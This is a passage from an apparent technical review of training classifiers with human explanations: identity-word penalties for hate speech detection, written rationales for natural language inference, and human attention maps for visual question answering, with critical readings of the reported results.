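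To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected *New York Times* articles containing the listed words, 12,500 for the longer list and 5,000 for the shorter one. They assumed none of them was hate speech, so they counted every flagged article as an error. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | F1, Gab | Articles flagged, Gab classifier | F1, Stormfront | Articles flagged, Stormfront classifier |
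|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

For the Gab classifier, the light penalty removed about a quarter of the false positives on newspaper articles without lowering F1. The heavy penalty removed more than half but lowered F1 by 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 points for deleting the identity words. Kennedy and colleagues don't report accuracy on the Gab posts, but their precision and recall imply about 85.5% without guidance, 85.9% with the light penalty and 83.8% with the heavy one. The heavy penalty also reduced precision on Gab from 69.9% to 64.3%, so the classifier raised more false alarms there while raising fewer on newspaper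 articles.

Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average importance before and after guidance. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose into the top 20. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from context. But "stayed" and "alive" climbed even more places to reach the top 20, and neither has much to do with hatred.

### Highlights that include the identity words

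In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected highlights for individual posts, as earlier researchers had done for film reviews. Their dataset has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three people highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. They highlighted between five and six words per post on average.

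Supervising a network with these highlights is almost the opposite of supervising it with a word list. Annotators often highlighted the name of a group, because it is part of what makes a post hateful. "White" was one of the three most common content words in the highlights of offensive posts. The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because Mathew and colleagues used the highlights to supervise BERT's attention. A high target weight means that the network should use a word, but doesn't specify whether the word should count for or against the post. In normal posts, the target spreads attention evenly, so no identity word should stand out.

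They report three AUC scores for bias, each measuring how well the classifier separates toxic from normal posts. The subgroup score uses only posts that mention a given group. The false-positive score uses normal posts that mention the group and toxic posts that don't, while the false-negative score uses toxic posts that mention it and normal posts that don't. Each score is averaged over ten groups, with extra weight on the worst results.

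Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used the same posts in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They supervised just one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and only on hateful and offensive posts. The last column gives IoU F1, which counts a highlighted passage as found when its IoU exceeds 0.5.

| Training of BERT | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | False-positive AUC | False-negative AUC | IoU F1 |
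|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.130 |
| Highlights, Mathew and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.120 |
| Highlights, Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 | 0.539 |

For Mathew and colleagues, all three bias scores improved, while the accuracy gain amounts to about 15 posts out of some 1,900 and could be chance. Oddly, BERT's attention agreed slightly less with the highlights after training on them, so better agreement can't be what reduced the bias. They write that highlights improved every bias score for their smaller recurrent network too, but their table shows its false-positive AUC falling from 0.662 to 0.636. (Eilertsen and colleagues reprint the second figure as 0.691, which would be a rise.)

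Eilertsen and colleagues got nearly the reverse result. As they raised the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. They attribute the low subgroup score to guidance, but their own unguided network falls in the same range, so a difference between the two studies' setups is a likelier cause. The highlighted words also mattered no more to the prediction than in ordinary BERT, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.417 and 0.447 respectively. The pattern was similar on 7,000 Portuguese comments, mostly from Instagram, where IoU F1 rose from 0 to 0.716 and F1 for the labels rose from 0.903 to 0.910.

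A matching attention map can reveal little about how a network classifies a post. In one of the paper's examples, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, but the network still correctly classified the post as normal.

The labels limit what any method can achieve on this dataset. Agreement between annotators was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts whose labels looked inconsistent, and F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796 without them. However, they found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, and nearly nine in ten had counted as errors, so removing them was bound to raise F1. Researchers still use the dataset for new methods, including a recurrent network with supervised attention in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

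### What one word list can and cannot do

Kennedy and colleagues needed only a list of 25 words, while Mathew and colleagues needed two or three sets of highlights for each of about 11,400 hateful or offensive posts. A list also applies to comments that nobody has read, and in sentiment classification, a related task, it worked about as well as highlights. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained sentiment classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on other kinds of review. With one common attribution loss, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 92.1% without guidance, 94.6% with highlights for every example and 94.1% with a general list of emotional words. Lists did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation, where only one of the list-guided models failed less often than the unguided one.

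Toxic language exposes more of a list's weaknesses. It offers no protection to a group that its author forgot, and Kennedy and colleagues' newspaper test can't reveal the omission, because they selected the articles using the same words. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization*, as its title begins, tries to avoid the problem by rewarding BERT for spreading its attention over the context of every word, with no list at all. (*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) is the full title.)

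Implied hate is even harder to detect. Kennedy and colleagues cite a Gab post that repeats a politician's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa and adds that he was telling the truth. Recognizing the post as hateful takes background knowledge and reasoning across sentences. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) note in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that highlights can't supply that knowledge.

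### Fairness and the problem of substitutes

The fairness argument for guidance is that people can often identify illegitimate evidence even when they can't fully define the right answer. A kitchen shouldn't count as evidence that a photograph shows a woman, and the word "Muslim" shouldn't count as evidence that a comment is toxic. Gao and colleagues note that earlier surveys found more methods for detecting bias than for reducing it. An explanation loss is a way to reduce bias by using these judgments directly in training.

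The main objection to penalizing attributions on identity words is that the labels still contain the correlation. If comments about Muslims are more often toxic in the training data, a network penalized for relying on "Muslim" can rely on "mosque" instead. The attribution on "Muslim" would then be zero, but the classifier would still flag harmless comments. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal this, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" wouldn't, because "mosque" would still be there.

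Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured error rates as well as attributions on two collections of online comments, leaving out comments with slurs. They found that a classifier can become less sensitive to identity words while treating the groups less equally. One common remedy adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. For BERT, this reduced the average effect of swapping racial terms from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap in false-positive rates between comments mentioning black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in missed toxicity grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

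Penalizing attributions on identity words worked better. It consistently narrowed the gaps in missed toxicity for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. For religion, it also narrowed the gaps in accuracy and false positives. If the network had simply switched to relying on a substitute for each identity word, those gaps should have remained.

The evidence is weaker for false positives, which were the original complaint. BERT's false-positive gaps for race and gender were at most half a point before guidance, so there was little to narrow. These measures also compare one identity group with another, so they would not reveal a classifier that flags all of them too often. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not have had all the improvements.

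They also checked whether the penalty hides bias from later inspection. After guidance, some attributions, particularly those based on blanking out words or on the overall size of the gradient, still indicated which predictions would change when the group words changed. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had used attention. An auditor should therefore use a different explanation method from the one used in training. Measuring the effect of swapping group words in validation data worked better than any attribution method for choosing the fairest of several classifiers.

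Large language models have the same fault without any training on toxic comments. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to identify hate speech, its false-positive disparity between religions was 21.1 points, compared with 5.8 for fine-tuned BERT. Adding an instruction to be fair reduced Qwen's false-positive disparity to 4.7 points and raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 80.5%, although the disparity in accuracy grew slightly. For a model that takes instructions, adding a sentence to the prompt is a much easier first step than training with an explanation loss.

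Asking a language model to find the biased predictions worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions on comments about race, and swapping the group words changed the flagged predictions less than the others. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, as the swap changed flagged predictions by an average of 4.4 points and the rest by 2.4. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on identity words produced a much clearer separation, with average changes of 5.0 points for flagged predictions and 0.1 for the rest.

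## Inference and commonsense: learning from written explanations

Written reasons can supply background knowledge that highlights can't. Hartmann and Sonntag reproduce a commonsense question about what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but has kept its shape. The answer is that it is full of air. The annotator highlighted "had a hole", and a written reason can add that air escapes through holes.

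The most studied written explanations come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence, the premise, and judges a second, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two can't both be true, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added highlights and written explanations to SNLI, an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs.

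| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | A 2-3 year old **blond** child is kneeling on a couch. |
| Hypothesis | The child has **brown** hair. |
| Label | Contradiction |
| Highlighted words | blond, brown |
| Written reason | The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond. |

SNLI contains many shortcuts. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "friends" is common in neutral hypotheses. A network given only the hypothesis can therefore predict 67% of the labels, although the task is to compare two sentences.

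Camburu and colleagues expected shortcuts to help less with writing correct explanations than with predicting labels. On the first 100 test pairs, a network that saw only the hypothesis predicted 66 labels correctly, while a similar network wrote only about seven correct explanations. The researchers conclude that shortcuts are roughly ten times less useful for explanations than for labels. That overstates the difference, because guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost none of the explanations. A network that read both the premise and the hypothesis wrote only about 28 correct explanations for the same pairs.

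### Reasons as input and as output

Training can use written explanations in three main ways. The model can take them as extra input, learn to generate them as a second output, or use them to identify which input words matter.

Human-written explanations make poor input because they reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the explanation, not the sentence pair, and it predicted the label with 96.8% accuracy. A person would also have to solve a new pair before explaining it, so Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation and another to predict the label from that explanation alone. The best version reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for ordinary training on labels. About 64% of the generated explanations they checked were correct.

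To use reasons as a second output, they gave a single network two tasks:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{reason}}$$

The loss $L_{\text{reason}}$ is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the words in the human reason. Because a reason has many words, this loss is much larger than the label loss, and the weight $\alpha$ (0.6 in the chosen model) balances the two. Test accuracy was 83.96% with reasons and 84.01% without, so learning to write reasons neither hurt nor noticeably improved accuracy. When the model predicted the right label, only 35% of the reasons it wrote were correct.

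Some reasons can also produce new training data. Hartmann and Sonntag describe methods that turn a reason into a rule and use the rule to label more text. This suits formulaic reasons, such as that two people are married because the phrase "'s husband" occurs between their names. The reason about the blond child would be much harder to turn into a rule that applies to other pairs.

### Turning a sentence into attention targets

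Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the written explanations in e-SNLI to supervise attention. They marked every word in the sentence pair that also appeared in the explanation, ignoring common function words, and divided the target attention equally among the marked words. They did the same with the highlighted words and averaged the two targets.

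For the blond child, the highlights assign 0.5 each to "blond" and "brown". The reason marks those words, "hair" and both occurrences of "child", and assigns 0.2 to each of the five. The averaged target is 0.35 for "blond" and "brown" and 0.1 for the other three. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i(a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the target for word $i$, $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives it, and $H$ is the number of supervised heads. Stacey and colleagues supervised three of the twelve heads in BERT's last layer, which worked better than supervising all of them. They trained only on SNLI and averaged accuracy (in percent) over 25 runs.

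| Test set | Labels only | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard, pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched set | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched set | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS, pairs on which simple rules about syntax fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, intentionally difficult pairs with longer premises | 31.81 | 31.41 |

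The gains are small: 0.4 points on SNLI is about 39 of 9,824 pairs, and the HANS gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. But a good control supports them. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, SNLI accuracy fell to 89.50%, lower than with ordinary training, so the improvement came from which words the annotators chose, not just from the extra loss.

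Guidance also changed layers it didn't supervise. In the layer below the supervised one, the share of attention on the premise rose from 31% to 54%. This fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where a model has to use the premise. DeBERTa, a stronger model, barely improved with guidance. Its accuracy rose from 92.59% to 92.69%, or about ten more pairs classified correctly.

The method discards most of what distinguishes a written reason from a highlight. For example, it keeps the word "blond" but loses the statement that blond hair is not brown. On validation data, highlights alone raised accuracy by 0.52 points, reasons alone by 0.46 and the two together by 0.57. Hartmann and Sonntag suggest that the results were similar because annotators had been encouraged to reuse the highlighted words in their reasons.

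### When a reason adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, describe all these uses in one framework. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta\mid X,Y)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\int p(Y\mid Z,X,\theta)\,p(Z\mid X)\,dZ$$

$Z$ is information that would help with the prediction but isn't in the input, such as a background fact or a task detail. A reason that the model learns to write is added to $Y$, while one that it reads is part of $X$ or $Z$. Attention targets and gradient penalties change the prior $p(\theta)$, which makes some models more probable than others before any labels are considered.

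In this framework, a reason can help only if the model can infer $Z$ better from the input and the reason together than from the input alone. If a pretrained model has already learned that air escapes through holes, a reason stating this adds nothing.

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which labels alone leave out a lot of information. Each input is a list of 20 integers. In one example, the list starts with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The second integer in the list determines which pair from the explanation to compare by count, here 80 and 40. The list contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. If the second integer were 2, the model would have to compare the counts of 17 and 27 instead. Each of the 500 possible first integers has its own explanation and only ten training examples.

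Without explanations, the pretrained language model RoBERTa reached only about 62% accuracy on this task. Hase and Bansal then added a retrieval model that finds useful explanations in the training set and attaches them to the new input, so nobody has to write an explanation at test time. During training, they withheld each example's own explanation because it could leak the label. Accuracy rose above 98%, compared with only 87% from training on ten times as many examples without explanations.

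The success depended on several conditions. Accuracy fell to 55% without the first integer, which links each list to its explanation. The explanation also has to be useful for other examples, and the classifier has to learn to interpret it. The classifier and the retrieval model must both work reasonably well before either can help train the other.

One of their experiments tested whether explanations could steer a model away from a shortcut. They made the two pairs agree in every training example, so that counting the wrong pair also gave the right label, then tested the model on lists where the pairs often disagreed. Even perfectly retrieved explanations did not steer the model to the right pair, and accuracy was about 75%. Explanations that named only the right pair also failed, even when the wrong pair did not predict the label in training. A person would read such an explanation as an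 instruction to count those two integers, but the model processed them as two more integers at the end of a list.

On real data, retrieval made no significant difference. With the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.06% without explanations and 91.41% with them. Results were similar on SemEval and TACRED, two datasets for classifying how two things named in a sentence are related. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of their conditions must fail on these datasets, but they can't tell which. For e-SNLI, relevance is a plausible candidate. For example, the explanation "Not all babies are blonde" shows why one pair is neutral but is of little use for a pair about firefighters.

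The evidence for a failure is weaker than it looks, though. SemEval had only 203 explanations for 7,016 training examples, and TACRED had only 169 for 68,124. On e-SNLI, the 95% interval for the effect extended 0.79 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a 0.4-point gain like the one Stacey and colleagues found with 25 runs.

### Reasons against planted cues

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested whether writing a reason keeps a model from relying on a shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci, a language model with 175 billion parameters, either to answer directly or to write a reason before answering. People wrote the reasons in the training data.

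To plant a shortcut, they selected 1,000 training examples so that all the positive ones had an irrelevant property and none of the negative ones did. They did this separately for four properties: an above-average input length, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters found by an algorithm. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where the property did not reveal the label.

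The table shows each result without and with reasons. The last two columns give averages over the four planted cues, and the correlation measures how closely the model's answers follow the cue.

| Task | Accuracy, no cue planted | Accuracy, cue planted | Correlation with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE: which sentence makes more sense | 97.0 → 95.6 | 91.9 → 91.7 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| CREAK: is a claim true | 84.2 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 79.1 | 0.54 → 0.23 |
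| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another | 91.6 → 89.2 | 71.4 → 84.4 | 0.49 → 0.18 |
| SBIC: is a post offensive | 79.0 → 75.0 | 68.4 → 70.8 | 0.37 → 0.29 |

The method has a large effect on CREAK and e-SNLI, and it requires no knowledge of the shortcut. Most of the guidance in earlier sections depends on someone marking the right evidence or identifying the wrong kind of evidence, whereas these annotators explained their answers without knowing what the shortcut would be.

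A likely explanation is that the cue, input length, predicts the label perfectly but is little help in predicting the words of the reason. To write that children must be present if someone can see them smiling, the model has to use the content of the premise. Once written, the reason nearly determines the label.

This would also explain the weak result on SBIC. Ludan and colleagues give the example of a harmless post explained with the reason that it "does not imply anything offensive". A model can learn to produce a stock phrase like that from the cue alone. With length as the cue, accuracy on SBIC was 50.4% without reasons and 53.4% with them, both close to chance. Ludan and colleagues report a much bigger fall in SBIC's average correlation, to 0.161, but the four values they list average 0.287, so the table above uses that figure.

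However, when no cue was planted, reasons lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, by 1.4 to 4.0 points. A project whose data contain no strong shortcut could therefore end up with a worse classifier. Ludan and colleagues found that smaller models lost more accuracy and gained less robustness, possibly because they write poorer reasons. Concurrent work on two other datasets also found that larger models benefited more, but in that work reasons sometimes made models less robust when training data were plentiful.

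Ludan and colleagues report that the method also works well when the reasons come from the model itself rather than from people.

### Reasons from a larger model

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used reasons written by PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to train much smaller T5 models. They gave PaLM a few worked examples and asked it to reason through each training input before answering. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, for instance, PaLM might write that area equals length times width, a rule that a small model would otherwise have to work out from many answers.

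The small model learns to predict the label and to write the reason, and a prefix on the input selects the task. The loss is $L_{\text{label}}+\lambda L_{\text{reason}}$, much as in the joint network of 2018. At test time, users ask only for the label, so the model doesn't spend time writing a reason and no longer needs PaLM.

A T5 model with 220 million parameters did better when trained on reasons and labels for one-eighth of e-SNLI than when trained on labels alone for the full dataset. Training with reasons also beat label-only training with 75% less data on ANLI, 25% less on commonsense questions, and 20% less on arithmetic problems. On one benchmark, a T5 model with 770 million parameters trained with reasons on 80% of the data beat PaLM, while label-only training on all the data struggled to match it. However, PaLM had seen only a few examples of the task and had not been fine-tuned.

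A large saving in data can correspond to a small gain in accuracy. When Hase and Bansal trained RoBERTa on e-SNLI, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 549,367 examples raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.1%. If T5 learns at a similar rate, a method that is two or three points more accurate could appear to make most of the dataset unnecessary.

Even so, the result contrasts with four earlier studies, listed by Hase and Bansal, in which training models to write human reasons as a second output did not improve performance on the task. Some of those models were pretrained too, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference. PaLM's reasons may contain more that the small model doesn't know than the human reasons did. Hsieh and colleagues measured accuracy and data savings, not reliance on shortcuts, so their main results can't show whether the small models used better evidence. Both studies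 from 2023 used models that are now far behind the strongest ones, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

### A reason is another output

The main objection to training on written explanations is that a network can learn to produce them as an extra output without changing how it computes the answer. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that models learned to write coherent explanations with no effect on their task performance.

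The joint network of Camburu and colleagues illustrates the problem. It predicts the label before writing a reason for it, so the reason can't influence the prediction. When they tested the network on MultiNLI, which covers many genres of English, it predicted 57% of the labels correctly, well above the third that guessing would give. But only 2% of its reasons for the correct labels were right, and most were nonsense or off topic, so the network wasn't using its written reasoning to predict those labels.

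When the model writes the reason first, as in the GPT-3 experiments, the reason can affect the answer but doesn't have to, because the model still has access to the original input when it answers. Ludan and colleagues do not claim that the reasons are faithful and use them only as a training signal.

Predicting the label from the reason alone prevents that, but then the phrasing of a reason can reveal the label even when its content is wrong. Annotators often wrote that "just because" one thing is true "doesn't mean" another is, which signals a neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues had the least informative of these explanations rewritten, about 11% of the dataset, but their networks still learned the pattern. One network correctly predicted a contradiction between a doctor looking through medical manuals and a man eating a sandwich, but its reason was that nobody can look at "a medical and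 a book at the same time". As with selected passages, the predictor can depend entirely on an explanation that makes no sense to a reader.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, propose two conditions that a model must meet if its reasons are to reflect how it chose its labels:

- Robustness equivalence: when noise is added to the input, the label and the reason should either both hold up or both deteriorate.
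- Feature-importance agreement: the input words that matter most for the label should also matter for the reason, and the other way round.

Both conditions are necessary, so failing either is evidence that a reason is unfaithful, but passing both doesn't establish that it is faithful. Suppose a network has learned that "friends" in a hypothesis means the pair is neutral. It predicts "neutral" and generates the explanation that the two people might not be friends. Both outputs depend on the same word, so noise that hides it would disturb both. The network would pass even though its prediction didn't depend on whether the premise says they are friends.

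Planted cues can expose this kind of failure because the experimenter knows which shortcut to look for. For a model that writes its reason first, another test is to edit the reason and see whether the answer changes. If reversing the reason leaves the answer the same, the model was not relying on it. The same question arises for current language models that write long reasoning before they answer.

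## Questions about images

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and gives a short answer. Asked "What color are the bananas?", a model may answer "yellow" even when the bananas in the photograph are green. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, explain that this shortcut is easy to learn because the words "color", "banana" and "yellow" are the same every time they occur, while bananas look different in every photograph. A network therefore links the words to each other sooner than it links them to the fruit. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the problem because most photographed bananas are yellow.

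### Changing the usual answers

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged an existing collection of questions into a test called VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They grouped questions that begin with the same few words and have the same answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Every model they tried did much worse on VQA-CP than on the original arrangement.

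A low score on VQA-CP shows that a model relies on which answers were common in training, but a model can raise its score without using the image. If "no" is the usual answer to a type of question in training and "yes" is the usual answer in the test, a model can improve just by answering "no" less often.

The human guidance for most of these experiments comes from VQA-HAT, a dataset that Das, Agrawal and colleagues presented in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). They showed people a blurred photograph and a question, and asked them to sharpen the parts they needed to answer it. The sharpened parts form a map of what mattered for that question. When they compared these maps with the attention of the models of the time, the two did not seem to cover the same places.

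### Penalizing the wrong ranking

Selvaraju and colleagues used these maps to train a network with a method they call HINT. Their base network, UpDn, works on regions of the image rather than pixels. An object detector proposes a few dozen regions and describes each with a list of numbers, and UpDn combines these lists with the question to choose an answer.

HINT gives every region two importance scores. The human score is $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where the two terms are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region's box. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The network's score $\alpha_r$ is the gradient of the right answer's score $o$ with respect to the region's numbers $P_{ri}$, added up over all of them. The two scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only the order in which they rank the regions:

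$$\alpha_r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial P_{ri}},\qquad L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from the human map. Suppose the human map ranks a banana first, a table second and a fruit stand third, and the network's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the banana and the table are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.3. Training can reduce it by raising the banana's score or lowering the table's.

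The model can also reduce the loss by relying less on the photograph as a whole. If all three scores shrink to a tenth of their size, the loss falls to 0.03, even though their order is still wrong. The ranking loss only compares regions with one another, so it doesn't control how much the photograph matters relative to the question.

With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to the network's attention, which left accuracy at 39.37%. Attention is an early step, and later layers need not use the regions it selects. To check how well gradients and attention reflect the network's decisions, they hid regions one at a time and recorded the change in the answer's score. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.48 for gradients and 0.10 for attention.

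The network's explanations became modestly more similar to the human ones. The rank correlation between its scores and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, address a problem that HINT does not, which is that a network can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, their base network based its answer on the banana in his hand but still said "hot dog", because that answer was more common in training.

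Their method starts from a set of six objects that are likely to matter. One loss makes the right answer depend more on some object in this set than on any object outside it. A second loss then compares the right answer with up to five wrong answers that the network currently prefers:

$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in B}w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a_{\text{right}},v^*)\big)$$

$S$ is the same summed gradient as in HINT, and $v^*$ is the object in the set that most influences the right answer. If the gradient on the banana is 0.5 for the answer "hot dog" and 0.2 for the answer "banana", training reduces the difference of 0.3. The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the right answer, so training hardly penalizes a network for preferring "cattle" to "cow".

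Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.17% with the VQA-HAT maps. It reached 49.45% when Wu and Mooney instead took the key objects from sentences in which people justified their answers. On about 20% of test questions, down from 35.5%, a wrong answer depended more on the key object than the right answer did.

They also ran a version that used no human explanations and took its objects from the nouns in the question and answer. It reached 48.47%, less than a point below the others, although its object sets contained only 54 to 57% of the objects in the human-based sets. This was an early sign that the choice of regions might not matter much.

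### Guidance with the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained both methods with the human scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important, and again with random scores. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs. The last column shows a separate experiment on VQA v2, the original arrangement, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

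| Guidance | VQA-CP test | Yes/no questions | Other questions | VQA-CP training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Self-critical, human regions | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
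| Self-critical, irrelevant regions | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Self-critical, random regions | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without regions | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

("Other" leaves out counting questions, on which no version exceeded 14%.)

On VQA-CP, training with the wrong image regions worked as well as training with the right ones. Even random scores, redrawn on every pass through the data, gave 48.1% accuracy for HINT and 49.2% for self-critical reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains came from regularization. They argue that the extra loss disturbs what the network learned about the usual answers, which helps on a test where those answers have changed.

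The yes/no results support them. These questions make up about 30% of the test set, judging by how the averages combine, and account for about 90% of HINT's gain. "No" is the more common answer in training, but "yes" is more common in the test, so the networks improved mostly by losing a bias towards "no".

The last row of the table, 48.9%, comes from a penalty that uses no regions. For 1% of the training questions, Shrestha and colleagues added a second loss that treats every answer as wrong, including the right one. It pushes down hardest on the highest-scoring answers, so a "no" with a score of 0.8 is pushed down four times as strongly as a "yes" with 0.2. With equal weights on the two losses, full convergence would only halve both scores and leave "no" ahead, so the effect presumably depends on brief fine-tuning.

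Shrestha and colleagues also point to the drop in training accuracy, arguing that a network that really used the photograph would improve on both sets. This argument is weaker than the decisive evidence from the random regions, because a network that stops using the shortcut should lose accuracy on the training set, where the shortcut works.

The human regions did have some effect. On the other questions, self-critical reasoning scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. The overall average hides this difference because random regions did better on yes/no questions. HINT's score on VQA v2 also fell less with human regions than with random ones. But the penalty that uses no regions did about as well on the other questions and better on VQA v2, so the annotation brought no advantage over a much cheaper method.

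Most of the correct answers from HINT and self-critical reasoning did not rest on the right evidence. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the largest gradient was among the three that people considered most relevant. HINT met this criterion for 29.8% of its correct answers and self-critical reasoning for 19.8%. Both figures were higher than when the methods were trained with irrelevant or random regions.

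### Four objectives

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) sought guidance that passes the random-region test. Their method adds four objectives to the label loss. In the definitions below, $e$ marks the regions that people consider important and $u$ marks the rest. The input $x_e$ keeps only the important regions and $x_u$ only the unimportant ones, with every number in a removed region replaced by −1. The model's attribution is $\tilde e$, and $\tilde e_u$ is the part of it on unimportant regions.

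$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{foreground}}&=\text{cross-entropy}\big(f(x_e),\,y\big)\\
L_{\text{uncertainty}}&=\text{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_u)\big)\\
L_{\text{invariance}}&=\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1\\
L_{\text{alignment}}&=-\cos(e,\tilde e)
\end{aligned}$$

- Foreground-only training asks for the right answer when the model receives only the important regions.
- The uncertainty objective uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the model, given only unimportant regions, considers every answer equally likely.
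- The invariance objective penalizes any attribution on unimportant regions, after scaling the whole attribution to length 1. Ying and colleagues also tried comparing the model's outputs with and without some unimportant regions, but this worked less well.
- The alignment objective rewards an attribution that points in the same direction as the human scores. The paper prints it without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would push the two apart.

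Suppose there are three regions, people mark only the first as important, and the attribution is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The invariance penalty is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.6. An attribution of (1, 0, 0) fully satisfies both objectives. With (−1, 0, 0), the important region counts against the answer, and the invariance penalty is still zero, but the cosine has its worst possible value.

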